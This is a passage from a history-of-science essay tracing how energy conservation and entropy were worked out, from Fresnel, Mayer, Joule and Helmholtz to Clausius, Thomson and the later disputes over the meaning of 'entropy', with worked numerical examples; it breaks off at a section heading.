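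In an unpublished note, probably from the summer of 1819, Fresnel found that at other angles his reflected and refracted rays had the wrong total living force. He had assumed that the ether moves back and forth along the ray, as air does in a sound wave. He kept the conservation principle and questioned this assumption, suggesting that the ether might also move sideways. Sideways motion could also explain polarization, and he soon adopted it for all light.

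By 1823 Fresnel was using the conservation of living force as one of the equations from which he calculated reflection at any angle. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, he found that the size of the reflected vibration, relative to the incoming one, is sin(a − b)/sin(a + b), where a and b are the angles of the incoming and refracted rays, measured from the perpendicular. At 60 degrees, the same glass reflects 18 per cent of this light. Physicists still use the formula, although they have given up the ether.

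Fresnel needed an exact quantity, but others argued without one. Michael Faraday discovered in 1821 that a wire carrying a current can circle a magnet continuously. André-Marie Ampère argued the next year that magnets at rest could never keep such a motion going against friction, so something in the wire must be moving. In 1829 the physician Peter Mark Roget used a similar argument against the theory that mere contact between two metals drives the current in a battery. He objected that such a battery would produce current for ever without using anything up. Faraday made the same objection in 1840 and traced the battery's power to chemical action. A year later the chemist Justus Liebig reasoned that the zinc a battery consumes must limit its power, and concluded that coal would remain a far cheaper source of power.

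All these arguments used only the half of the later principle that rules out getting power from nothing. Roget's version would have allowed some power to disappear. Katzir concludes that the principle grew out of its uses, and that researchers could reason well with parts of it without a clear concept of energy.

But physicists could not always use the vague version to decide between theories. Christoph Pfaff, who defended the contact theory, replied in 1845 that gravity is also an inexhaustible source of motion. Answering him requires distinguishing a force from the work it does. Gravity pulls forever, but a weight that has reached the ground can do no more work until someone lifts it. Faraday's argument did not rule out the contact theory either, since in 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed how to make the theory consistent with conservation of energy.

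### Mayer's calculation from the specific heats of air

Robert Mayer, a German physician, had drawn a distinction of this kind before Pfaff wrote. He came to the subject as a ship's doctor in the Dutch East Indies, where he noticed that his patients' venous blood was unusually bright. According to Fowler's lecture notes, *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*, Mayer thought this was because the body burns less food to keep warm in the tropics. But food also powers muscles, which can either produce heat by friction or raise a weight. What the body took in as food could equal what it gave out as heat and work only if a certain amount of work counted as a certain amount of heat.

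Mayer's *Remarks on the Forces of Inorganic Nature* (1842) starts from the maxim that a cause equals its effect. By a "force" he meant something that can change form but cannot disappear. The raised position of a weight is a force in this sense, because the weight loses height as it gains motion, but gravity is not, because it pulls without diminishing. When friction stops a motion, heat appears, and Mayer concluded that the motion had become heat. He thought motion has to cease in order to become heat, so he did not regard heat as a kind of motion.

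Much of this is metaphysics, but the paper ends by stating that warming some water by 1 °C is equivalent to letting the same weight of water fall about 365 metres. Mayer did not publish the calculation behind this figure until 1845.

French experimenters had found that a given amount of air in a cylinder needs more heat for the same rise in temperature when the piston can rise than when it is fixed. Mayer held that the extra heat goes into the work of pushing the piston up against the atmosphere. If so, one can calculate the work and the extra heat, and their ratio gives the mechanical equivalent of heat. *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014) sets out this calculation for one cubic centimetre of air in a tube with a cross-section of one square centimetre.

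- Warming the air by 1 °C makes it expand by 1/274 of its volume, so the piston rises by 1/274 of a centimetre.
- The atmosphere presses on the piston like a weight of 1,033 grams. Raising it takes 1,033/274 = 3.77 gram-centimetres of work, or 0.0377 gram-metres.
- A gram of air needs 0.267 calories per degree at constant pressure. The ratio of the two specific heats is 1.421, so at constant volume it needs 0.267/1.421 = 0.188. A calorie here is the heat that warms one gram of water by 1 °C.
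- The air weighs 0.0013 grams, so the extra heat is 0.0013 × (0.267 − 0.188) = 0.000103 calories.

Dividing 0.0377 by 0.000103 gives 366 gram-metres of work for each calorie. One gram of water would therefore have to fall 366 metres to gain enough motion to warm it by one degree.

Mayer's method was sound but his data were poor, since the same calculation with modern specific heats gives the modern figure of about 427 metres. He had assumed, however, that none of the extra heat goes into changing the air internally as it expands. In support he cited an experiment by Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, in which air rushed into an empty vessel with no overall change of temperature. According to Kipnis, few of Mayer's contemporaries thought that this settled the matter. Mayer's paper also compared a falling weight with a shrinking Earth, which Kelvin called a "false analogy" in *On the dynamical theory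 of heat*, but the calculation does not depend on this comparison.

Carl Holtzmann, a teacher in Mannheim, made a very similar calculation in 1845 and got 374, but he believed that heat is conserved and rejected the idea that it turns into work. To show that heat turns into work, someone had to find that heat disappears when it does work, because a fixed ratio between the two does not show that one becomes the other.

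### Joule's measurements

James Joule began by asking whether electric motors could replace steam engines. He then measured, in several unrelated ways, how much heat a given amount of work produces. He gave his results as the number of pounds that must fall one foot to warm a pound of water by 1 °F. In these units, Mayer's value is 665 and the modern value is about 778.

| Method | Year of report | Value |
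|---|---|---|
| Electric currents generated by turning an electromagnet | 1843 | 838 |
| Water forced through narrow tubes | 1843 | 770 |
| Expansion of compressed air | 1845 | 795 |
| Paddle-wheel in water | 1845 | 890 |
| Paddle-wheel in water, later trials | 1847 | 781.5 |
| Paddle-wheel in sperm oil | 1847 | 782.1 |
| Paddle-wheel in mercury | 1847 | 787.6 |
| Paddle-wheel in water, final trials | 1850 | 772.7 |
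| Paddle-wheel in mercury, final trials | 1850 | 774.1 |
| Cast iron rubbed on cast iron | 1850 | 775.0 |

The early values are not very close. Single electrical runs in 1843 gave 896, 1,001 and 1,040. The tubes and the first paddle-wheel both used the friction of water, yet their values differed by about 15 per cent. In *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1845), Joule averaged these two values, combined the result with slightly revised figures for electricity and air, and got 817. He declared the equivalence proved and remarked that one could hardly expect better agreement from such delicate experiments.

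He was claiming slightly more than his data supported, because they did not rule out the rate differing by several per cent from one process to another. But all four figures he used were within 10 per cent of 817, even though they came from processes as different as an electric current, expanding air and stirred water. If work and heat had no fixed relation, there would be no reason to expect the figures to be so close.

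Joule's experiments with air also tested whether heat is converted into work. Compressed air cooled when it did work by expanding against the atmosphere. When Joule let it expand into an empty vessel, where it did no work, the cooling in one part of the apparatus balanced the warming in another. This result supported Mayer's assumption far better than Gay-Lussac's experiment had. Gustave Adolphe Hirn, an engineer in Alsace, later showed that the steam in a large industrial engine gives the condenser less heat than it receives from the boiler.

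For his final series, in a paper with the same title as the 1845 report, Joule let two lead weights of about 29 pounds each fall a little over five feet, twenty times in all, to turn a paddle in water. This warmed the water by only about half a degree Fahrenheit, but he could read his thermometers to one two-hundredth of a degree. He ran matching trials with the paddle at rest to measure how much heat the water exchanged with the room. In the trials that used rubbing cast iron instead, the friction made a loud noise, so he estimated the work lost as sound. He and another observer judged how much force it took to make a cello string audible at the same distance, and he subtracted 50 foot-pounds from a total of about 6,000.

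Joule's final values for water, mercury and iron differ by only 0.3 per cent. They test the equivalence less widely than his earlier values, because all three come from friction experiments with similar apparatus and the same kind of thermometer. Comparing them would not reveal a shared error, and all three are in fact slightly too low. The American physicist Henry Rowland later traced much of the discrepancy to Joule's mercury thermometers. Joule's 1850 summary of his earlier work also leaves out the awkward value of 890.

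Other experimenters at first found less agreement. In the metric units of Mayer's result, where Joule's final value is about 424, Hirn got 370 from friction and 425 from drilling. In 1858 he suggested that the equivalent might depend on the method. Rudolf Clausius, who judged Hirn's paper for a prize in Berlin, advised him to try again on the assumption that the equivalent was constant. Hirn then got 432 from the friction of water and 424.5 from crushing lead. Such advice could lead an experimenter to keep only the results he expects. But physicists also had a separate reason to prefer some methods, because stirring a liquid wastes less work and heat than most other ways of producing friction. Kipnis dates general acceptance of a constant equivalent to the mid-1860s.

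### Helmholtz's argument

In 1847 Hermann Helmholtz, then a young army surgeon, showed in *Über die Erhaltung der Kraft* ("On the Conservation of Force") how to get from a table of exchange rates to a conserved quantity.

Suppose that some bodies move from an arrangement A to an arrangement B under the forces between them. On the way they can do work, for instance by raising a weight. Suppose that they do 10 units of work by one route and that 8 units are enough to bring them back by another. Each round trip would then leave 2 units of work from nothing, and a machine could repeat it for ever. If this is impossible, every route from A to B must yield the same amount of work. Each arrangement therefore has a definite amount of work in store compared with any other, and Helmholtz called this amount the sum of the "tensions". Whatever the bodies lose in tensions as they move freely, they gain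 in living force, so

½mv² + tensions = constant.

For these bodies, then, the total is a function of state, fixed by their positions and speeds.

Apart from the names of its terms, the equation was Lagrange's. But Lagrange had deduced it from certain kinds of forces, while Helmholtz started from the impossibility of getting work from nothing and asked what forces must be like. He concluded that all forces in nature must be attractions and repulsions that act along the line between particles and depend only on their distance. Katzir notes that he also derived conservation in the other direction, starting from such forces. Friction was then no longer an exception, because the living force that seems to disappear has gone into motions of particles too small to see, or into tensions between them, and both appear to us as heat. The living force that Leibniz had said was dispersed among small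 parts could now be measured with a thermometer and Joule's conversion rate between heat and work.

Helmholtz applied the same accounting to electricity, magnetism and chemical action. For example, he calculated how the heat released by discharging a Leyden jar (a device for storing electric charge) should depend on the charge and the size of the jar, and his result agreed with existing measurements. He trusted Joule's early figures less because he thought they were too rough.

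The weakest part of Helmholtz's argument was the claim that all forces depend only on distance, since magnetic forces between electric currents do not fit it easily. Physicists later dropped the claim but kept the conservation law, which suggests that the evidence for the law never rested mainly on his picture of particles. His essay had little effect at first. The leading German physics journal rejected it, and few people outside Germany knew of it before an English translation appeared in 1853. Around the same time, Thomson and the engineer William Rankine brought the word "energy" into general use in physics. Kipnis went through about 200 papers and books from 1840 to 1870 and found that the mechanical equivalent of heat came up far more often than energy or its conservation.

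### One discovery or many?

In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn described energy conservation as a simultaneous discovery. He named twelve "pioneers" who had each grasped essential parts of it. Four of them, Mayer, Joule, Helmholtz and the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding, combined a general statement with numbers. Kuhn offered three reasons for the timing: scientists knew of many processes that convert one kind of effect into another, they were interested in engines, and German philosophy of nature encouraged belief in a single indestructible force.

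Later historians have doubted that the dozen people credited with discovering energy conservation found the same thing, or that they worked independently. If they had, their agreement would be some evidence that the quantity was real. Yehuda Elkana argued that they were solving different problems and reached different results. The British group wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another, while the Germans were concerned with animal heat and with what nature conserves. Crosbie Smith held that energy physics was a cultural construction that Thomson and his allies in northern Britain built to suit their own technical and religious concerns. On his account, promoting the idea mattered more than formulating it first.

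Kenneth Caneva, a former student of Kuhn's, expanded the group to twenty in *The Emergence of Conservation of Energy in the Nineteenth Century* (2026). He found that only Mayer and the chemist Friedrich Mohr had both a concept of energy and the principle that it is conserved. The others reached these ideas in stages, through exchanges with one another. In *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, Caneva adds that nearly all of them knew some of the others or their work, and that Mayer's publications were much better known than historians had thought. He gives the main credit in the 1840s to Faraday's argument about batteries and to Liebig's confused writings on animal heat, which set both Mayer and Helmholtz thinking.

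In his survey, however, Kipnis found hardly any response in the 1840s to the general statements by Faraday, Liebig and Mohr, and he thinks that the measured equivalent of heat led to the general principle. This doesn't strictly contradict Caneva's finding, because a writer can influence a few important readers without being cited often. Katzir disagrees with Caneva on another point, arguing in *The use of the conservation of living force before Helmholtz* (2023) that mathematical mechanics contributed more to the principle, and to Helmholtz's work in particular, than historians usually think.

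These objections weaken the argument from many independent discoverers much more than the argument from measurements. Mayer's figure depended on French data about air, and Joule could not have influenced those data, most of which were older than his experiments. With accurate specific heats, the same calculation agrees with the paddle-wheel measurement to within about one per cent. Smith's account may explain why physicists reorganized their subject around energy, but it does not explain this agreement.

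### Why physicists called energy real

Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh and a close ally of Thomson, took conservation as proof that a thing exists objectively. He argued in the 1870s that we believe in matter as something outside our minds because nobody can create or destroy it. Nobody can create or destroy energy either, so he concluded that it is as real as matter. Force fails this test because a person with a long lever can turn a small force into a large one, which disappears as soon as they let go. Tait considered "force" a convenient name for the rate at which energy changes with distance or momentum changes with time.

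Conservation of a total does not say where the energy is. A unit of energy could vanish in London and appear in Manchester at the same moment, and the total would not change. In 1884 John Henry Poynting gave a stronger law for electricity and magnetism. From James Clerk Maxwell's equations he calculated how much energy each region of space contains and how much flows across its boundary. In modern notation, the flow through each unit of area is

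S = E × H,

where E and H are the electric and magnetic fields and S points at right angles to both.

On this account, the energy that heats an ordinary wire surprisingly enters through its sides and does not travel along inside it. Suppose a wire one metre long has 10 volts between its ends and carries a current of 2 amperes, so that it turns 10 × 2 = 20 watts into heat. The electric field along the wire is 10 volts per metre. The magnetic field runs around the wire, with strength 2/(2πa) amperes per metre at its surface, where a is the wire's radius in metres. The energy flow therefore points inward from the surrounding space. Multiplying the two field strengths together and then by the surface area, 2πa × 1, gives exactly the 20 watts that heat the wire.

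Oliver Lodge concluded in 1885 that energy has an identity as well as a quantity. He reasoned that if energy must pass through every point between its source and its destination, one could in principle label a portion of it and follow its route, as one can with a piece of matter. This went beyond Poynting's equations, which fix only the total flow into or out of a closed region. Adding a flow that circulates in loops, so that as much leaves every region as enters it, changes no measurement of heat or work. In 1890 Heinrich Hertz doubted whether following energy from point to point had a clear meaning yet. Even if the route were certain, a region that receives energy from two sides contains only a total, and nothing marks which part came from which side.

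Critics also denied that energy must be a real thing because it is conserved. In *Naturalism and Agnosticism* (1899), the philosopher James Ward argued that the conservation principle shows only that measured changes are equivalent, not that some thing survives them. When 772 foot-pounds of work disappear and a pound of water warms by a degree, physicists observe one change and then the other, but no common substance that was first work and then heat. He also objected to statements about the total energy of the universe, which no one can measure and which might not be a definite amount.

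On this view, energy is a measure of equivalence, like monetary value. A house and a cargo of wheat can have the same price without containing a common ingredient. Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, thought that physicists pictured energy as a substance partly because of historical accidents in what they chose to measure. *On the Energy Concept Problem*, a more recent historical study, likewise argues that Mayer and Joule discovered that a magnitude is conserved, not that an indestructible entity exists, and dates the treatment of energy as a thing to the 1880s. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald took the opposite view furthest and tried to base all of physics on energy alone. In *Cassirer and Energetics*, Giovanelli connects that controversy to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's contrast between concepts of substances and concepts of functions, which express relations.

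The critics were right that energy does not fit the idea of a substance well. A suitcase on a moving train has no kinetic energy for the passenger beside it but a good deal for someone on the platform. Yet energy is less arbitrary than the comparison with money suggests, because people can change a price by agreement, but no agreement will let them get 900 foot-pounds of work from the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree. One therefore need not decide whether energy is a thing to accept it as a genuine variable whose value limits what any machine, animal or battery can do.

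Tait's test also accepts too many quantities, because any combination of conserved quantities is conserved. An isolated system's total energy multiplied by its total electric charge passes the test, for example, but this product is no more informative than Hempel's hage. The test also wrongly rejects temperature, which is not conserved but determines which way heat flows, and entropy, which increases in an isolated system whenever heat passes from a hot part to a cold one.

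## Entropy: how Clausius arrived at it

In the 1820s engineers were improving steam engines largely by trial and error, and nobody knew whether the improvement had a limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that there is a maximum amount of work a given quantity of heat can produce, and that it depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In his proof he assumed that heat is conserved, which Joule's experiments later contradicted. Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, arrived at entropy between 1850 and 1865 by working out how much of Carnot's theory he could keep.

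### Carnot's limit

Carnot noticed that an engine needs cold as much as it needs heat. Steam takes heat from the furnace and gives heat to the cold water in the condenser. If everything around the engine were as hot as the furnace, the steam could not condense and the engine would stop. He compared the engine to a waterfall, whose power depends on how much water falls and how far. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) points out that heat in this analogy corresponds to the mass of the falling water, which is the same at the bottom as at the top.

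Heat can also fall without doing any work, as it does when a hot body touches a cold one. The best possible engine would therefore never bring bodies of different temperatures into contact. Carnot imagined such an engine, with air in a cylinder, a hot body A and a cold body B:

1. The air touches A and expands, pushing the piston. It draws heat from A and stays at A's temperature.
2. The air expands further without touching either body, and cools to B's temperature.
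3. The air touches B while the piston compresses it. It gives heat to B and stays at B's temperature.
4. The piston compresses the air further, away from both bodies, until it is as hot as A and back at its first volume.

The air is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder and the engine gives out more work than it takes in. Every step can also run backwards, and the engine then uses the same net amount of work to carry heat from B to A.

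Suppose this engine produces 10 units of work from every 100 units of heat it takes from A, and someone invents an engine that produces 20. Half of the new engine's work would be enough to drive Carnot's engine backwards, returning the 100 units of heat to A. Both bodies would be as they were at the start, with 10 units of work left over. Carnot did not accept that work could come from nothing, so he concluded that no engine, whatever substance it uses, can do better than a reversible one.

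This proof seems to require that heat is conserved. Carnot assumed that once the air was back in its initial condition, it had given B exactly as much heat as it took from A. Without that assumption, running the engine backwards might restore A but leave B changed, so the extra work might not have come from nothing. Carnot wrote that nobody had ever disputed the assumption. Another engineer, Émile Clapeyron, kept it when he put the theory into equations and diagrams in 1834.

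### Thomson's dilemma and Clausius's way out

William Thomson had good reasons to believe both Carnot and Joule. Carnot's theory had proved useful, for example when Thomson's brother James used it to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. But Carnot held that an engine uses up no heat, while Joule held that heat and work can be converted into each other.

Thomson himself saw a serious difficulty in Carnot's theory. Heat that passes along an iron bar from the hot end to the cold end does no work, although the same fall of heat through an engine would have produced some. If work comes from the fall of heat, the bar destroys a capacity for work that nature should not be able to lose. Yet in 1849 Thomson still preferred Carnot's assumption, because he expected "innumerable other difficulties" without it. According to Saslow, Thomson also had no evidence that heat could turn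 completely into work with nothing else changing.

In his 1850 paper *On the Moving Force of Heat*, Clausius pointed out that Carnot had made two separate claims. The first was that an engine produces work only when heat passes from a warm body, A, to a cold one, B. The second was that no heat is lost on the way. Only the second conflicts with Joule's results. An engine could take 100 units of heat from A, turn 10 into work and pass the other 90 to B.

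But Carnot's proof then fails. The better engine would take 100 units from A, turn 20 into work and give 80 to B. Carnot's engine, running backwards, would take 90 units from B, add 10 units of work and return 100 to A. The 10 units of work left over would come from the 10 units of heat that B lost, so energy would be conserved.

Clausius found a different objection to the better engine. If it runs just long enough to drive Carnot's engine in reverse, it takes 50 units of heat from A, produces 10 units of work and gives 40 units of heat to B. Carnot's engine uses that work to take 90 units of heat from B and give 100 to A. Altogether, 50 units of heat have passed from the cold body to the warm one, and nothing else has changed. Clausius observed that heat never behaves like this, since it always tends to even out temperature differences. He could therefore keep Carnot's limit by replacing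 the conservation of heat with a new principle, that heat cannot pass by itself from a colder to a warmer body.

*Rudolph Clausius (1822–1888) and His Concept of Mathematical Physics* (Orphal, 2022) describes how Clausius worked. Clausius published no experiments, but derived consequences from a hypothesis and compared them with other people's measurements. For example, engineers believed that steam expanding in an insulated cylinder stays on the verge of condensing. Combined with Regnault's new data, conservation of heat implied that the steam would end up above the temperature at which it condenses, while the equivalence of heat and work implied that some of it would condense. An engineer named Pambour had found that steam leaving a locomotive was at the temperature where steam of that pressure begins to condense. This counted against conservation of heat, but did not settle whether Clausius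 or the engineers were right, because a little water carried along with the steam could easily escape notice.

In 1851, Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) gave up the idea that heat is conserved. In a paper that year, he acknowledged the recent work of Clausius and Rankine. He based Carnot's limit on the principle that heat cannot turn into work with no other change, and showed that this principle is equivalent to Clausius's.

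### A common measure for two changes

Clausius was still dissatisfied with his version of Carnot's theorem, because it did not show clearly what kind of law the theorem was. A reversible engine turns some heat into work and lets other heat pass from a warm body to a cold one. Running the engine backwards undoes both changes. Clausius called these changes "transformations", and in an 1854 paper reprinted in *The Mechanical Theory of Heat* he looked for a number, the *equivalence value*, that would measure both on a single scale. He wanted the values in any reversible cycle to add up to zero.

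Thomas Aquinas College's *The Discovery of Entropy and its Significance* reconstructs Clausius's reasoning in 22 steps. The main idea is to assign a value to each conversion or transfer of heat. The value of producing heat Q at temperature t from work must be proportional to Q and can otherwise depend only on t, so it can be written as Q × f(t). Turning the same heat back into work has the value −Q × f(t). The passage of heat Q from temperature t₁ to t₂ has the value Q × F(t₁, t₂).

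In Carnot's engine, body A supplies both the heat that becomes work and the heat that passes to B, which makes the two hard to separate. Clausius therefore imagined an engine with a third body to supply the heat that becomes work. He ran one such engine forwards with the third body at temperature t, and another backwards with the third body at t′. The heat that passed from A to B in the first engine returned to A in the second. The only remaining changes were that heat Q had disappeared at t and heat Q′ had appeared at t′, so

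Q′ × f(t′) − Q × f(t) = 0.

One can also describe this result as the passage of Q from t to t′, together with the production of Q′ − Q from work at t′:

(Q′ − Q) × f(t′) + Q × F(t, t′) = 0.

Together the two equations give F(t, t′) = f(t′) − f(t). Letting heat pass from one temperature to another therefore has the same value as turning it into work at the first and producing it again at the second. This left one unknown function, f, which Clausius wrote as 1/T. Producing heat Q from work then has the value Q/T, and letting it pass from a warm body at T₁ to a cold one at T₂ has the value Q/T₂ − Q/T₁.

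For example, a reversible engine running between 600 K and 300 K (kelvins, or degrees Celsius plus about 273) might take 200 joules of heat from the hot body, turn 100 into work and pass 100 to the cold body. If T is the temperature in kelvins, the conversion of heat into work has the value −100/600, or −1/6. The passage of heat from the hot body to the cold one has the value 100/300 − 100/600, or +1/6, so the sum is zero.

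### Why the divisor is absolute temperature

When Clausius first wrote 1/T, T stood for an unknown function. Thomson had meanwhile turned to Carnot's theorem for a temperature scale independent of any material, because the efficiency of a reversible engine depends only on the two temperatures it runs between. But Saslow notes that the theorem determines only which temperatures are higher, not the size of a degree.

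Thomson's first scale, in 1848, made each degree of fall yield the same work from a unit of heat. Its numbers follow the logarithm of the temperature in kelvins. The step from 150 K to 300 K therefore has as many degrees as the step from 300 K to 600 K, and there is no lowest temperature. He soon changed to a scale on which the temperatures of the two bodies are in the same ratio as the heat that a reversible engine takes from one and gives to the other:

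T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

An engine that takes in 200 joules of heat and gives out 100 therefore runs between two temperatures, one twice the other. Temperature defined this way is called *absolute temperature*. It is the right divisor because the equation can be rearranged as Q₁/T₁ = Q₂/T₂, which means the cold body gains as much heat divided by temperature as the hot body loses.

Clausius reached the same scale through gases. He assumed, as Mayer had, that a gas expanding at constant temperature absorbs only as much heat as the work it does. It followed that T is proportional to the pressure of a gas heated at constant volume, so T is the Celsius temperature plus about 273. By then Regnault, and Joule and Thomson together, had found the assumption very nearly true for air. Clausius still told readers who doubted it that they could keep treating T as an unknown function, since the rest of his theory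 did not depend on the assumption.

Evidence also suggested that this was not peculiar to gases. Clapeyron had calculated a related function of temperature from measurements on boiling ether, alcohol, water and turpentine, and in 1850 Clausius had found that it supported the same T.

### Two routes to the same gas

In 1850 Clausius had also compared two routes a gas can take to become hotter and larger. It can expand and then warm, or warm and then expand. He gave no figures for the heat each route takes, but they are easy to calculate for one mole of a monatomic ideal gas, which helium closely resembles. In this example, the gas starts at 300 K with volume V and ends at 600 K with volume 2V.

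Such a gas obeys pV = RT, where R is 8.314 joules per kelvin, and its internal energy is (3/2)RT. Heating it from 300 K to 600 K at constant volume does no work, so the heat it absorbs is

(3/2) × 8.314 × 300 = 3,741 joules.

When one mole of an ideal gas expands at constant temperature, its internal energy stays the same, so it must absorb as much heat as the work it does. Adding up pressure times each small change in volume from V to 2V gives RT × ln 2, where R is the gas constant and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The heat absorbed is 1,729 joules at 300 K and 3,458 joules at 600 K.

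| | Expand at 300 K, then heat | Heat, then expand at 600 K |
|---|---|---|
| Heat absorbed while expanding | 1,729 J | 3,458 J |
| Heat absorbed while warming | 3,741 J | 3,741 J |
| Total heat | 5,470 J | 7,199 J |
| Heat ÷ temperature while expanding | 5.76 J/K | 5.76 J/K |
| Heat ÷ temperature while warming | 8.64 J/K | 8.64 J/K |
| Total of heat ÷ temperature | 14.4 J/K | 14.4 J/K |

The temperature changes during warming, so each small amount of heat has to be divided by the temperature at that moment. Adding up the results gives (3/2)R × ln(600/300), or 8.64.

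The gas ends in the same state either way, but it absorbs 1,729 joules more heat on the second route because hot gas pushes harder and so does more work as it expands. Heat is therefore not a function of state. But if each amount of heat is divided by the temperature at which the gas absorbs it, the total is the same on both routes. This total equals the change in a function of state that Clausius later named *entropy*.

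We can see why the division works by writing out the heat absorbed in a small reversible step:

dQ = (3/2)R dT + RT dV/V.

The last term contains the temperature as well as the volume, so the heat needed to expand the gas depends on how hot it is at the time. Dividing by T gives

dQ/T = (3/2)R dT/T + R dV/V.

Now one term depends only on temperature and the other only on volume, so the order of the steps makes no difference. Dividing by T² would give different results for the two routes, about 0.040 and 0.030. For this gas, a divisor that depends only on temperature must be T or a constant multiple of T for the routes to agree.

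Clausius's argument about cycles shows that every substance has an entropy, which a calculation for one gas cannot do. If two reversible routes between the same conditions gave different totals of heat divided by temperature, a body could go out by one and return by the other, and the total for the round trip would not be zero. Some combination of engines could then move heat from cold to warm with no other change, which Clausius held to be impossible. Helmholtz had argued in much the same way for energy, but what he ruled out was getting work from nothing.

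### Why the total rises

All of this applies to reversible changes, which Clausius described as a limit that real processes approach but never reach. If 600 joules of heat flow through a metal bar from a body at 600 K to one at 300 K, the hot body loses 600/600 = 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the cold body gains 600/300 = 2, so the total rises by 1. Friction that turns 300 joules of work into heat at 300 K also raises the total by 1, because the heat adds entropy and work carries none.

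The rise in entropy is less obvious when air rushes into an empty vessel, because no heat flows. Suppose that a mole of ideal gas at 300 K doubles its volume in this way. It does no work and its temperature stays the same, so it ends in the same condition as after the slow expansion in the table. Its entropy must therefore have risen by 5.76 joules per kelvin. In the slow expansion, the body that supplied the 1,729 joules of heat lost the same amount of entropy, so the total did not change. Here nothing else loses entropy, so the total rises. One must therefore calculate an entropy change along a reversible route between the two conditions, even if the actual process was irreversible.

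The total cannot fall, for the same reason that no engine can beat Carnot's. If some process lowered it, reversible engines, which leave the total unchanged, could undo the other effects of the process until the only remaining change was that heat had passed from a cold body to a warm one. A reversible process cannot raise the total either, because running it backwards would lower it. This argument does not apply to irreversible processes, so they may raise the total.

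This also answers Thomson's question about the iron bar. None of the 600 joules that flow through it disappear, but a reversible engine between the same two bodies could have turned 300 of them into work, and that opportunity is lost. Multiplying the rise in entropy, 1 joule per kelvin, by the temperature of the cold body, 300 K, gives those 300 joules of lost work.

Entropy is therefore not conserved, but it is still a real quantity. We can compare the entropies of two states of an isolated system to find which could have come first, whether the system contains steam, metal or air. We can't use total energy for this because it is the same before and after a process, and the same would be true of entropy if it were conserved.

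### Disgregation and the naming of entropy

Clausius thought his theorem was still too abstract to grasp, and in 1862 he set out to find its "precise physical cause". He also wanted to cover changes that, unlike cycles, leave a body in a new condition. He suggested that heat always acts by loosening the connections between molecules, and he called the degree to which the molecules are separated the *disgregation* of the body. It is greater in a liquid than in a solid, and greater still in a vapour. It depends on more than the distance between molecules, because melting ice increases its disgregation even though water is denser.

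To make this measurable, Clausius proposed a law that the work heat can do in any rearrangement of a body is proportional to the absolute temperature. The increase in disgregation is that work, expressed in units of heat, divided by T. The work includes both pulling molecules apart against their own attraction and pushing back the surroundings. For an ideal gas, the increase is R times the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes, which is the 5.76 in the table. The other 8.64 comes from the heat that the gas actually contains, and Clausius's entropy is the sum of the two.

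Clausius had withheld this part of his theory since 1854 because it implied that the heat actually present in a body depends only on its temperature and not on how its molecules are arranged, and most physicists then thought otherwise. *Clausius' Disgregation*, a study of the abandoned concept, cites a historian's view that Clausius considered disgregation more fundamental than entropy, which he used mainly as a summary. In an 1867 lecture on the second law, he introduced entropy only in the closing paragraphs. The chemist August Horstmann also used disgregation in his work on chemical reactions, but later textbooks omit it.

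A footnote in the 1862 paper suggests one reason why disgregation did not last. Clausius admitted there that physicists usually know only the sum of the heat present in a body and the heat used to separate its molecules, not each amount. Calculating disgregation requires telling the two amounts apart, which takes a theory of what is happening inside the body. Entropy requires only measurements of heat and temperature along a reversible route, so people could measure it without agreeing on the explanation that disgregation was meant to provide.

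By 1865 Clausius had a more practical aim, which was to put the equations of the theory into forms that others could easily use. In *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations* he gave the function of state its own symbol, S, with

dS = dQ/T

for any reversible change. He could have called it the "transformation content" of a body, but he preferred a name from an ancient language that would be the same in every modern one. He took "entropy" from the Greek word for transformation, and Clausius explained that he had made it resemble "energy" on purpose because the two quantities were so closely related in their physical meaning.

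He ended the paper with two laws: the energy of the universe is constant, and its entropy tends towards a maximum. Thomson had already argued that the universe must be approaching a final state. Clausius acknowledged that the second law went further than his calculations. He had not yet worked out how to assign an entropy to radiant heat, the heat that crosses empty space from the sun and stars.

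## Entropy: how physicists and chemists came to accept it

Clausius had defined entropy correctly by 1865, but for almost forty years people used the word for different things, including its opposite.

William Rankine had found an equivalent quantity even earlier. In 1854 he introduced a "thermodynamic function". When a body slowly takes in heat, this function rises by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature. Rankine had started from a model that physicists soon gave up, in which heat consisted of tiny atmospheres whirling around atoms. In the 1877 edition of his *Sketch of Thermodynamics*, Tait called Clausius's equivalence value "nearly identical" with Rankine's function. Tait was still complaining in an 1892 letter, *Peter Guthrie Tait to H. Poincaré*, that Henri Poincaré's textbook did not mention Rankine.

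Tait used the word "entropy" to mean the energy still available for work. In a passage from 1868 that Today in Science History reprints, he called it an excellent word, but thought Clausius had given it to the negative of the idea that people most naturally want to express. Using his own definition, Tait wrote that the entropy of the universe tends continually to zero.

James Clerk Maxwell followed Tait in the first edition of his textbook *Theory of Heat* in 1871. He then read the work of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs and saw the mistake. In a footnote to the 1875 edition, he admitted that he had misstated Clausius's meaning and brought "great confusion into the language of thermodynamics".

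The two meanings differ by more than a sign. Maxwell showed that the most work a body can do in given surroundings is

(E − E₀) − T₀(S − S₀),

where E and S are its energy and entropy now, E₀ and S₀ are their values once it has come to the temperature and pressure of the surroundings, and T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. A hot brick can therefore do more work in a cold place than in a warm one, although its entropy is the same in both. Available energy is not a function of the brick's state alone.

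The correction spread slowly. In 1879 Tait, in *On the Dissipation of Energy*, was still asking for a word for available energy, and Thomson offered "motivity". In 1885 the Cambridge chemist George Liveing avoided the word "entropy" in a book on chemical equilibrium because he feared that students had learned Maxwell's old meaning.

### The dispute in *The Electrician*

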